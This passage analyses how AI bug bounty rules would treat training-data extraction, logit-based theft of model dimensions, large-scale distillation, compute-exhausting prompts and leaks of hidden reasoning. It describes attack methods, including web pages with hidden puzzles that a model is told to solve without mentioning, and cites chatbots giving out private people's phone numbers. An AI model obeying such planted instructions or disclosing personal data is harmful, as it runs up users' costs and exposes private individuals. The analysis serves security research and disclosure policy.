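Microsoft counts a finding only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident in the result, but it doesn't define "sufficiently." An attacker who can guess whether Ana was a patient only slightly better than chance presumably wouldn't meet this requirement.

These ratings also affect rewards, since Microsoft's Copilot bounty pays nothing for low-severity flaws. A researcher could earn a reward for showing that a particular confidential record was in the training data, but not for getting Copilot to reproduce the text of a published novel.

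Microsoft's scale is more precise than Google's rule, which has only two outcomes and doesn't clearly cover membership inference. But it has a similar practical problem. Researchers usually don't know what data a model learned from or how Microsoft has classified it, so they may have to submit a report to find out whether their finding matters.

#### OpenAI's offer to academics

OpenAI may reward academic research on training data and model safety under its July 2024 rules. Researchers send their papers to a dedicated email address, which Dropbox had used in January.

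This arrangement suits extraction better than an ordinary bug report would. Nasr, Carlini and their colleagues needed thousands of outputs and three weeks of computing time to show how much ChatGPT had memorized, and one strange reply would have proved little. But researchers can't tell from the offer what sort of paper would qualify or how much it might earn.

The rules also conflict with this kind of research because researchers must stop testing when they come across other people's data. A team that followed this literally would have to stop at the first stranger's phone number, so it couldn't measure how often phone numbers appear. OpenAI may not have meant the rule to cover information from public web pages, but it has no exception for such information.

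The safety bounty OpenAI opened in 2026 does not list training-data extraction among its main categories. OpenAI might argue that its secret training data falls under the clause on proprietary information. This reading would protect OpenAI's interest in the dataset more clearly than the privacy of the people whose data it contains.

### What Meta accepts

According to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), the company opened its generative AI features to bounty researchers in 2023 and gave them more detail in 2024 on which reports about its large language models were in scope.

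As of April 2026, Meta invited reports of "integral privacy or security issues" with its language models. One example it gave was being able to "leak or extract training data" through model inversion or extraction attacks. *Model inversion* generally means working backwards from a model's responses to the data it learned from. "Extraction attacks" can also mean copying the model itself, but Meta's example is about training data.

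Unlike Google's rule, Meta's doesn't require the extracted data to be sensitive or non-public, so read literally it could cover a model that recites a software manual. But the word "integral" suggests that Meta wants reports of serious problems, and its general rules limit the bounty to flaws that create a security or privacy risk, which Meta reserves the right to judge. Meta would probably reject a report about a recited manual. A report about a list of private addresses would have a good chance, even if the addresses had once been online.

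Most of Meta's exclusions concern social media and ordinary software. They include spam, social engineering, crashes in apps running on outdated systems, and access to public profile pictures. Unlike OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, Meta does not name jailbreaks, hallucinations or offensive output. It probably rejects most of these reports anyway, because one of its main reasons for closing a report is that the software bug creates no security or privacy risk. That reason would apply to a chatbot that swears at its user.

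In its review of 2024, Meta worded the rule on training data almost the same way, but without the words "leak or". Meta doesn't explain the addition. It may be deliberate, since "leak" could cover a model that outputs training data when nobody is attacking it. The later rules also list meta.ai, the website of Meta's assistant, as a product that researchers may test.

They also cover Private Processing, the protected servers on which WhatsApp handles sensitive data. Researchers can test these only by invitation, for rewards of up to $300,000. Meta's overview of its top rewards for 2026 lists no amount for language models, so researchers can't tell from it what a training-data report might earn. Meta said it had already received "several impactful reports" on its generative AI tools by early 2025, but it didn't describe them.

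### An AI privacy flaw without a model failure

A serious flaw in Meta's assistant could expose users' prompts and images without any memorization by the model. Meta AI can generate an image from a written prompt and then edit it. Sandeep Hodkasia's *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts* (2025) explains that each edit request contained a number identifying the image to be changed. Meta's server never checked whether that image belonged to the person making the request, so any logged-in user could substitute the number of someone else's image and receive that image and its prompt.

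Hodkasia, who founded the security company AppSecure, reported this on December 26, 2024. Meta applied a temporary fix a month later and a full one in April 2025. It found no evidence of abuse and paid $10,000.

People's prompts can be as private as anything in a training set, and some Meta AI users had probably described things they would never post. But the prompts came from a database, and the model behaved normally throughout. The flaw was a missing ownership check, the standard example of a bug that an engineer can fix in one place. Hodkasia could also prove it with two test accounts, without arguing about whether the text was real, memorized or sensitive.

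Microsoft makes this division explicit. Its AI ratings for disclosed information apply only when someone obtains the information by using the model itself. If the leak comes from another source, such as a badly configured storage account, Microsoft uses its ordinary rules. Those rules would also cover Hodkasia's finding, even though the product was an AI assistant.

Meta also distinguished the flaw from a design choice with a similar effect. In June 2025, a month before Hodkasia's account appeared, Malwarebytes reported that the Meta AI app was showing people's conversations in a public feed, often without their realizing it. According to Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025), Meta insisted this was not a bug because the users had shared the conversations. Hodkasia, however, could reach conversations that nobody had shared. As with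 GitHub's rule on accepted code changes, the classification depended on a user's click, even though many users evidently didn't understand what they had clicked.

### A private person's phone number

Suppose Ana once wrote to her town council to object to a building project, and the council published a scan of her letter, which included her mobile number. Hardly anyone has opened the file. Years later, someone asks a chatbot for Ana's phone number, and the chatbot provides it.

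Incidents like this have become common. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, asked five chatbots for his phone number. ChatGPT gave an old but real one, which it seems to have found in a PDF of a records request he made in 2016. The other four refused. But refusals vary by product and by request. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, cites a test by the technology site Futurism in which Grok, one of the four that refused Novak, gave correct home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who weren't public figures.

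Chatbots sometimes give a private individual's phone number to users looking for a business. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) describes a user who asked for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that in three months a Spanish engineer got at least eight calls or messages meant for pharmacies and other businesses.

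#### Where the number came from

The chatbot may have memorized Ana's number from its training data, found it through a web search, or hallucinated a number that happens to be hers. The reply looks the same in each case, but only the first is training-data extraction. A number found through a search may never have been in the model.

In Novak's case, the model appears to have searched the web. A researcher could rule out a search in Ana's case by asking the model again with web access switched off. If the model still gives her number, it is very unlikely to have guessed it. Even given the correct area code of a ten-digit number, it would have a one in ten million chance of guessing the other seven digits.

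Chance is a better explanation for the train company incident. Many possible phone numbers are in use, so one that a model makes up will fairly often belong to a real person. The OECD entry describes the incident as a malfunction that breached someone's privacy. That is true wherever the number came from, but a bounty reviewer would need to know its source.

#### What each company would decide

Assume that the model memorized Ana's number and the researcher can show it.

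Google would probably reject the report. The number is sensitive, but the criteria also require it to be non-public, and anyone can open the council's page. Ana might object that a page nobody reads is public only in a technical sense. Google doesn't say whether information counts as public when people can find it but are unlikely to.

Microsoft's rating would depend on how it classified the data. It would rate the finding Low and pay the researcher nothing if it treated the page as public, but Important if it treated a private person's contact details as confidential wherever they appeared. Microsoft's example of reconstruction describes a copy that the attacker couldn't have made without access to the model. Ana's number doesn't fit that example well, because a patient attacker could have found the letter without the model.

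OpenAI's 2024 rules would treat the reply as an issue with the model's content, and one phone number probably wouldn't count as a security impact on OpenAI's service. A paper showing that the model gives out thousands of numbers might qualify for an academic reward.

Ana's best chance is with Meta because its rule covers leaked training data and doesn't exclude public sources. Meta also takes contact details seriously elsewhere, paying up to $30,000 to researchers who can discover personal information, including phone numbers, about the people in an advertiser's target audience. However, it doesn't treat access to information people have shared publicly on Facebook as a flaw, and a reviewer might apply the same reasoning to a letter on a council's website.

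#### Whether the public page should settle it

There is a good argument for rejecting Ana's report. The chatbot didn't cross a trust boundary, because the person who asked could already read the page. The council caused the exposure and can end it. If companies paid for every public phone number a model can repeat, researchers could send in entries from old directories, and the money would do little for anyone's privacy.

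But a model makes the number much easier to get. Someone who wants to harass Ana could get it even without knowing that she ever wrote to the council. No access control protected the number before, but in practice it was hard to find, and bounty rules based on authorization don't account for that protection. Microsoft's question about what an attacker could do without the model comes closer to doing so, especially if reviewers ask how much work the attack would take as well as whether it is possible.

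The argument for rejection is weakest after the council takes the letter down. A search engine will eventually stop showing the page, and the number will no longer be public. But a model that has memorized the number can keep outputting it until its developer blocks the answer or retrains the model, so the model may be the easiest place to find it. Google's rule doesn't specify whether information has to be non-public when the model learns it or when the researcher reports it. Applying the rule at the time of the report would be better for people like Ana, because a researcher could then report the copy she can't delete.

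## Theft and copying of a model through its own interface

Training-data extraction recovers text that a model learned from, but an attacker may instead want the model itself. There are three ways to take it. A thief can break into a server and download the model's weights. A customer can send the model carefully chosen queries and calculate some of its weights from the replies. A competitor can collect many of the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called *distillation*. *Model extraction* refers to the two methods that use only the model's interface. In all three cases, the main victim is the company that wrote the bounty rules, not another user.

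A server that lets strangers download its files has an ordinary security flaw, even if those files are model weights. Microsoft judges such a download of weights under its ordinary rules, as it does other leaks that bypass the model. A researcher who finds that the weights are accessible should not copy them to prove it. OpenAI requires researchers to stop testing when a flaw exposes its confidential data, and Anthropic forbids them to download or keep any data they collect.

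### How output scores reveal a model's width

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that queries alone can recover exact information about a small part of a commercial model.

To pick each token, a language model computes a score for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, which for GPT-4 has about 100,000 entries. Most of the network reduces the text so far to a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state. The final layer then computes the scores by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, *W*, which has one row for each token and one column for each number in the hidden state. The model's width, *h*, is usually a few thousand, far smaller than the vocabulary, and gives a rough idea of how large the whole model is.

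Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two. Its final layer turns a hidden state (*a*, *b*) into the four scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*. An outsider who sends three prompts sees only the last column of this table:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Third | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

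The first two rows of scores are not multiples of each other, but the third is twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two rows. The *rank* of a table of numbers is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank stays at two however many prompts the outsider sends, so the width must be two.

The real attack works the same way. If *Q* is the table of scores and *H* the table of hidden states, then *Q* = *W* × *H*, and the rank of *Q* cannot exceed the model's width, *h*. The rank grows as the researchers send more prompts, until it reaches *h*. Because of rounding errors, no row is an exact mixture of the others, so the researchers measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction and look for a sharp drop. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047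 directions. For five of the six open models tested, the estimate was within one of the true width. The estimate for the sixth, GPT-2 Small, was 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same calculation also recovers *W*, the matrix in the final layer, but only up to an unknown transformation. In the tiny model, for example, doubling every hidden number and halving every entry in the matrix would produce exactly the same scores, so nobody who sees only the scores can tell the two versions apart.

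No commercial interface returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise any token's score with a setting called *logit bias*. The researchers could use logit bias to bring each token into the top five in turn, then work out its score from the returned probabilities.

### What the researchers recovered

Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, but the researchers tested only OpenAI's models because they could get advance permission only for those.

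| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers recovered the final layer only from ada and babbage, then deleted it. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. But *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) described the same weakness that month and estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096.

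None of this produced a usable copy of a model. Carlini and colleagues recovered none of the layers before the final one and saw no obvious way to recover them, because those layers do more than multiply by a matrix. They also saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the final layer.

The researchers give the timeline in a blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They notified the companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both restricted queries that combine logit bias with reported probabilities. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but still possible. Anthropic had nothing to change because it had never offered logit bias.

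The finding suits a bug bounty under OpenAI's fixability argument, because engineers could restrict a setting without retraining anything. Finlayson and colleagues would prefer companies to leave the leak open, because each model's scores have a recognizable pattern that customers can use to check whether a company has quietly changed the model it serves. The check is useful to customers, but the company bears the harm from the leak.

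### How the bounty rules would treat the experiment

Google's criteria, published less than three months before the researchers wrote to the companies, cover attacks that extract "the exact architecture or weights" of a confidential model and exclude imprecise extraction. Google could have rejected both of the researchers' findings under these criteria. They had found the exact widths, but a width is only one detail of an architecture. Their copy of the final layer was nearly perfect apart from the unknown transformation, so it was not exact.

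Google's 2025 rules seem even stricter. Miliani (2025) reports in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* that the parameters must be complete, detailed and confidential, so a single layer would not qualify. McDade (2025), in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, puts the maximum for model theft at $5,000, a quarter of what Google pays for rogue actions. Paying only for extraction of the whole model gives researchers little reason to report the first step toward it, although Google evidently thought that step was worth fixing.

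Microsoft's broader rule covers the ability to "infer or extract" a model's architecture or weights. It rates a finding Critical if the information is confidential, Important if it is "general", and Low if it is public. Read literally, the rule could make learning one confidential width as serious as stealing another user's files without that user clicking anything. Microsoft's staff would probably rate it lower, since they treat the ratings as guidelines. They might also send the researcher to OpenAI, because Microsoft wants flaws in the OpenAI model behind Copilot reported there.

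Microsoft's example of model theft is a "functionally equivalent copy" made only from the model's responses. The research that Microsoft cites uses this idea narrowly. Carlini and colleagues draw on the same research to distinguish a copy that behaves like the original on every input from one that performs as well on a particular kind of task. Distillation normally produces the second kind, so a competitor's coding model trained on Copilot's answers would probably not fit Microsoft's example unless Microsoft interprets it loosely.

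Under its July 2024 rules, OpenAI may reward academic research on topics that include the disclosure of model weights. The 2024 experiment would fit well. Researchers would still need to get permission first, as Carlini's team did, because the rules forbid accessing confidential OpenAI data. OpenAI's safety bounty also covers proprietary information, of which weights are an obvious example, so a similar finding might now earn a public reward.

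Mozilla runs 0DIN, a bounty program that pays for flaws in many developers' models. Its *Program Scope* lists the program's top reward, $15,000, for "extracting or deducing" a model's parameters and architectural details, and $100 for a system prompt. A model's exact width seems to count as an architectural detail, though 0DIN might not pay the full amount for one number.

### Anthropic, Meta and open weights

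Anthropic's bounty rules do not mention weights, model extraction or distillation. Stealing a model from the company's servers would clearly involve its "infrastructure and code". A setting that leaks part of a model through the API should also qualify, because engineers would fix it in the infrastructure or code, but a reviewer could instead call the leak an issue with the model's responses.

The rules make this kind of research hard. Anthropic tells researchers not to use tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic", but finding the width of one GPT-3.5 model took up to 40 million queries. Anyone planning a similar test on Claude would be wise to ask Anthropic first.

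Meta's example of an extraction attack concerns training data, not weights. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, so nobody needs an attack to obtain them. Other programs explicitly address models that are already public. Google excludes extraction from models that are not confidential, and Microsoft gives the theft of public weights its lowest rating. 0DIN marks its category for weights as not applicable to BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience research project. It makes no such exception for the two Llama 4 models on its list, probably by oversight.

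If Meta keeps a model's weights private, a researcher who extracts them would have to qualify under Meta's general requirement that a report show a security or privacy risk. The report should have a good chance of qualifying, because losing the weights is a security failure in the ordinary sense. But Meta's rules don't specify how much of the model the researcher would have to recover.

### Distillation on a large scale

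Carlini and colleagues left open whether exact extraction threatened companies more than distillation did. Their 2024 blog post said that stealing or distilling a model was generally no cheaper than training one. By 2026, American companies were describing distillation as a way to get similar capabilities for a fraction of the cost.

Developers routinely distill their own models, using a large "teacher" to train a smaller "student" that is cheaper to run. Anthropic objects when others distill Claude covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's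 access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs.

Later figures were larger. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July.

The US government made similar accusations that month. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI has published that model's weights, so distilling it can't reveal secret weights, though it may raise other objections.

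These accusations come from a competitor of the Chinese labs and from a government that restricts their access to advanced chips. Anthropic also cites the campaigns as an argument for those restrictions. Its counts of exchanges may well be right, since it can see its own traffic, but they don't show how much of a student model's ability came from Claude.

Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, much of which companies hide. In Anthropic's own tests on a programming benchmark, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8% (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). This helps explain why OpenAI pays for reports of outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning.

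### Why companies treat distillation as abuse

Anthropic said the February campaigns violated its terms of service and its restrictions on use from China. The three US agencies also refer to breaches of terms of use. Fortune (2026) describes the disagreement as being over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

The emphasis on terms makes sense because distillation doesn't require any software to fail. A customer asks Claude a question and receives an answer, which is the service Anthropic sells. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. One such request is unremarkable, and Anthropic recognizes a distillation campaign only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

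Even then, the offense lies mainly in what the customer later does with the answers on computers Anthropic cannot see. No permission check on a single request could reliably distinguish a programmer who wants help from a lab that wants training data. This makes distillation a poor fit for a security bounty, which requires someone to show that a particular check is missing or broken.

The countermeasures are also mostly those a company would use against abusive customers. Anthropic bans accounts, asks suspicious users to verify their identity and blocks requests that its classifiers flag. It reports that it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That could make stolen data less useful, but customers the company wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why.

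Copying a model can also harm the copier's customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Some requests in the wider campaign contained internal code and working credentials. Moonshot's customers lost privacy because Moonshot forwarded their data, not because of a flaw in Claude that a researcher could report.

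### What a bounty could pay for

A bounty program could hardly reward a distillation campaign itself. To demonstrate one, a researcher would have to break the terms of service and send a huge number of requests. The result would show only that one model can learn from another's answers, which developers already know.

But a company can pay for reports of flaws that make a campaign easier. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of ways to get around controls on automated use and to evade account bans, both of which help a distiller keep thousands of accounts running. These rules and the clause on reasoning cover much of what Anthropic describes, although OpenAI doesn't mention distillation in either.

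One weakness that Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited looks much like an ordinary bug. Claude's API gave customers a reference to its hidden reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. The labs found they could use the reference in a new session and get Claude to write out the reasoning. Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* also shows that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning through a provider's interface.

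As part of the remedy, only the organization that made the original request can now use the reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to 许. An engineer can build and test that restriction, so an early report of the weakness would have been valuable. It is unclear whether such a report would qualify for Anthropic's bounty, as it was for Rehberger's data theft report, because the attack needed both a permissive interface and a model that could be persuaded.

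Persuading a model to reveal its reasoning without exploiting any such weakness is closer to a jailbreak. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. A public bounty for these techniques would attract the near-duplicates that Google worried about when it excluded jailbreaks.

The invite-only bounties for universal jailbreaks offer a better template. A company could give researchers test accounts and a fixed set of problems, then pay for a method that reliably recovers the model's full reasoning on all of them. Staff could easily grade the results by comparing them with the original reasoning, which the company already has. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest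 by around 90 to 99 percent. A bounty would test those defenses against people who are paid to report what they find.

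## Prompts that exhaust computing power or block a service

Some prompts make a model do much more work than others, so an attacker can cost an AI company or one of its customers a lot of money with far fewer requests than the millions a distiller sends. If enough of these prompts arrive, other people may get slow answers or none. An attack that stops people from using a service is called *denial of service*. OpenAI counts loss of availability as a security problem, but Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta generally don't pay for reports of denial of service.

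### Why some requests cost more

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes computing power, so a ten-page story costs more than a one-word answer. Reasoning models also write intermediate steps, which the user often can't see. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request like this:

cost ≈ cost per token × (tokens read + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

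The number of reasoning tokens depends on how the model interprets the prompt, and it can be much larger than the number of answer tokens.

Repeated tool calls also consume computing power, because an agent's model typically reprocesses the whole conversation after each call. If every call adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 tokens after the first call, 2,000 after the second, and 210,000 in total after 20 calls. Providers can avoid some of this work by storing earlier calculations, but an agent stuck in a loop still uses a lot of computing power.

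Developers who use a model through an API usually pay for every token, including hidden ones. Chatbot subscribers mostly pay a flat fee, so the company running the chatbot pays the extra cost.

### A puzzle hidden in a web page

An attacker can use indirect prompt injection to raise someone else's costs, as Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) showed in *OverThink*. They added a time-consuming puzzle to text that a reasoning model would consult to answer a user's question, along with instructions to solve the puzzle without mentioning it. The user still gets a correct answer and has little reason to suspect anything.

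The attack increased the number of reasoning tokens 13-fold on one set of factual questions, 46-fold on another, and 12-fold on problems that required several steps of reasoning. Coding agents used up to 17 times as many reasoning tokens when code and instruction files contained hidden puzzles.

It is hard to tell from reading a puzzle how much computing power a model will use on it. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku, but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

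In an updated version of their paper, Kumar and colleagues give the price of GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models, as $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens. Suppose an app uses this model to answer a question about a web page, and an attacker has hidden a Sudoku of about 300 tokens on the page:

| | Ordinary page | Page with the hidden Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Text read | 2,000 tokens, $0.12 | 2,300 tokens, $0.14 |
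| Hidden reasoning | 500 tokens, $0.14 | 21,580 tokens, $5.83 |
| Visible answer | 200 tokens, $0.05 | 200 tokens, $0.05 |
| Total | $0.31 | $6.02 |

The Sudoku makes the answer about 19 times as expensive. If 1,000 people ask about the page, the developer pays roughly $5,700 extra. This is only illustrative because the Sudoku figure comes from older models, and GPT-5.5 Pro might need more or fewer tokens. The extra cost also depends heavily on the token price. At GPT-3.5's 2023 price of $1.50 per million output tokens, the same Sudoku would add about three cents to each answer.

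Bounty rules treat these prompts differently depending on whom they harm. A user might slow down only their own session, or get more computing power than they paid for. An attacker might run up someone else's bill or stop the service for other people.

### Slow sessions and free usage

If Ana pastes a huge puzzle into a chatbot, waits ten minutes for the answer, and reports the delay as a vulnerability, her report would fail Microsoft's test of harm to another user because the delay affected only her. Other companies would probably reject it too, since reasoning models are supposed to spend longer on hard problems.

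If a user finds a way to use more than they paid for, the company loses money. For Copilot, GitHub considers request counts, quota resets and trial eligibility to be "billing matters rather than security boundaries". Reports of extra usage are ineligible, and GitHub's support staff handle them as abuse. A billing flaw qualifies only if it also crosses a security boundary, for example by consuming another organization's entitlement or revealing another customer's payment data.

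A researcher who finds a way to charge their requests to a different company can earn a reward, but one who finds a way to reset their own monthly limit can't, even though both get free usage.

GitHub's rule is easy to apply, but a quota also limits what a customer is authorized to use, so other companies could reasonably treat bypassing one as a security flaw. OpenAI and Google both accept reports of unauthorized access to features, which could include usage beyond a quota.

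Meta pays for reports of some flaws that mainly cost it revenue, though these are in advertising and promotions rather than AI. Its *Payout guidelines* offer up to $20,000 for flaws that allow unrestricted creation or use of promo codes, and up to $10,000 for ways around restrictions on ad credits.

Anthropic excludes rate-limiting issues on parts of its service that don't require a login. Its rules don't specify what happens if a logged-in customer gets around a usage limit.

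### Running up someone else's bill

The OverThink attack makes a model reason for too long, which harms the developer or user who pays for the tokens. The attacker doesn't receive any data or gain any permissions. Microsoft's AI severity scale has no category for cost, and reasoning for too long is hard to describe as a privileged action, so the attack would probably have no listed severity.

GitHub's phrase about another organization's entitlement might cover a version of this attack. Suppose a stranger files an issue with a hidden puzzle, and a company's Copilot agent uses up the company's monthly allowance on it. In a sense, the stranger has consumed the company's entitlement. But GitHub may have meant only cases where the stranger uses the allowance for their own work, and it doesn't pay for reports that show only that an issue's text can steer the agent. The broader reading seems fairer,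 because the company loses the same allowance either way. A researcher would have a stronger case if the attack also got around a spending limit the company had set.

OpenAI's safety bounty has no category for cost either. Its clause on hijacked agents requires a harmful action or a leak, and solving a Sudoku is harmless even when it is expensive. The clause on other potentially harmful actions might fit better if the researcher could show a large bill as evidence of "plausible and material harm". Kumar and colleagues tested their attack on OpenAI's own Codex. If the victim were instead an independent app built on OpenAI's API, OpenAI could answer that the app's developer should have limited spending.

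The name of the attack could affect its eligibility. Kumar and colleagues describe inflated API costs as a form of denial of service. That description would put the report in a category that Anthropic's rules exclude, even though the victim's service may keep working.

A limit on reasoning tokens would reduce the loss no matter how the attacker words the puzzle. It would also cut off some legitimate work, and a customer whose request reaches the limit may pay for an incomplete or empty answer. Kumar and colleagues found that the existing defenses they tested were largely ineffective or made the models worse at their tasks.

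### Stopping service for other people

Prompts that require a lot of computation can also take computing power away from other customers. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short, natural-looking prompts that keep reasoning models working for a long time. They tested the prompts on ten models, including commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Reasoning models used an average of 19,263 tokens for reasoning. Overall, the prompts produced six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary queries, and 98.4% of them got past a strict check of both prompts and responses.

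The researchers then simulated a service that shares its computers among many users. Even with a limit of 32,000 tokens per response, malicious requests that made up 10% of the traffic took up 64.3% of the computing time, and the service handled only about half as many ordinary requests as before.

That share is higher than the token counts alone would suggest. If malicious requests used six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary ones, a tenth of the requests would account for about 40–44% of the tokens. The ordinary queries in the simulation may have been shorter, or long responses may have used more computing power per token. An attacker would also need a huge number of accounts to supply 10% of the traffic to a service as large as ChatGPT. The attack seems more realistic against a small company that runs its own model.

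Anthropic excludes denial-of-service attacks from rewards but may make exceptions at its discretion. Microsoft also excludes them from its Copilot bounty, but notes in its severity scale for online services that, after case-by-case evaluation, it may fix flaws that allow some attacks requiring few attacker resources. A short prompt that triggers a lot of computation might qualify, so Microsoft could fix the flaw without paying for the report.

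Microsoft's rules are less clear about a flaw in ordinary software that lets malicious data stop a server. Its scale for online services rates one such flaw Moderate, and its Copilot bounty offers up to $5,000 for Moderate flaws of that type. But the bounty also excludes denial of service, with no explanation of which rule takes priority.

Meta lists denial-of-service attacks as out of scope, but its payout guidelines offer up to $5,000 for denial of service. That payment is probably for a flaw that lets an attacker crash someone's app. It appears beside rewards of up to $300,000 for remote code execution (running code on someone else's device), and Meta's *Mobile remote code execution* links the $300,000 maximum to memory errors in the company's phone apps. Meta lists no payment for denial of service alongside its reward for "prompt smuggling", which presumably concerns AI products.

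OpenAI's July 2024 rules don't list denial of service among the excluded model issues, and the categories of its safety bounty don't mention it either. A flaw that let one user block ChatGPT for others would fit OpenAI's definition of a vulnerability. But OpenAI tells researchers not to disrupt its systems, so they would have to prove the flaw without blocking anyone. GitHub's Copilot rules don't mention denial of service.

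Google's AI program covers persistent denial of service, according to SecurityWeek. The overload that Liu and colleagues simulated would probably not qualify, because the service should recover once the malicious prompts stop. An attack that left an AI feature broken in someone else's account would fit the category much better. Covering persistent denial of service goes beyond Google's early 2025 general bounty rules, which focused on the confidentiality and integrity of user data and did not mention availability as a qualifying harm.

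### Why companies forbid the test

In those general rules, Google asked researchers not to attempt denial-of-service attacks "out of concern for the availability of our services to all users". Microsoft prohibits "any kind of Denial of Service testing", and Anthropic also forbids it. To prove that a flood of requests can stop a service, a researcher may have to stop it for everyone. The result may also not be useful, since any service will fail under enough traffic.

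This reason doesn't apply to a single prompt that uses a lot of computing power. A researcher can send it from their own account and use the token count, if the interface reports it, to gauge how much computation it required. One request for 20,000 tokens should have no noticeable effect on a large service. Liu and colleagues measured the resources used by individual prompts and ran a simulation to estimate the effect of many. A bounty program could accept such evidence and still forbid tests of that effect on the live service.

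Companies have better reasons not to pay bounties for every prompt that uses a lot of computing power. Attackers can produce endless variations, as they can with jailbreaks. Some legitimate questions require just as much reasoning, so staff would have trouble deciding when a long response counts as a flaw.

Companies could more easily reward researchers for getting around a specific limit, such as a maximum response length or an organization's spending cap. A researcher could often demonstrate the bypass with one request, and staff could check whether the limit had worked. Engineers would also have a clear fault to fix, even if the model remained easy to distract with puzzles.

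### A mislabeled file in Claude Cowork

PromptArmor found a less clear case during the research in which it stole files from Claude Cowork. It gave Claude a text file whose name ended in ".pdf". After Claude tried to read the file once, every later message in that conversation produced an error.

PromptArmor thought an attacker could probably cause this through indirect prompt injection, by getting Claude to create a mislabeled file and then read it, but did not report demonstrating such an attack. The attacker might not need an injection, since a mislabeled file could have the same effect if the attacker sent it to someone who asked Claude to read it.

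As demonstrated, the flaw is an ordinary software bug that interrupts the user's own work. If an attacker could trigger it in another person's session, it would be a limited denial of service. The victim could presumably start a new conversation but might lose the context built up during a long task.

Anthropic would probably not pay for either version. Its exclusion doesn't distinguish between overloading a whole service and breaking one conversation, although a researcher could test the second without harming anyone. The bug also seems to be in the software around the model, which Anthropic's bounty otherwise covers, and engineers could probably fix it by checking a file's type before Claude reads it.

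Microsoft gives a Low rating to the closest example, a missing length check that forces a user to refresh the page. The Cowork error is somewhat worse because it lasts for the rest of the conversation, but it would still fall under Microsoft's exclusion of denial of service. Google's decision would depend on whether one permanently broken conversation counts as persistent denial of service under its rules. Google might well consider the harm too small.

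The harm would be greater if Ana's email assistant had the same bug and handled all her mail in one continuing conversation. A stranger could send her a mislabeled attachment, and the assistant would stop working until someone found the cause. A researcher could prove this with two test accounts and one email. Google would have good reason to accept that report, but Anthropic could still reject it under its current rules.

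## Invented package names in generated code

Bounty programs usually exclude hallucinations because a false answer doesn't give anyone access to anything. Generated code can be an exception. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, a stranger can publish one under that name, and the next person who follows the model's advice may install the stranger's code.

Programmers rely on *packages*, ready-made software that they install from public registries such as PyPI, for the Python language, and npm, for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish a package there, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. This makes the following attack possible:

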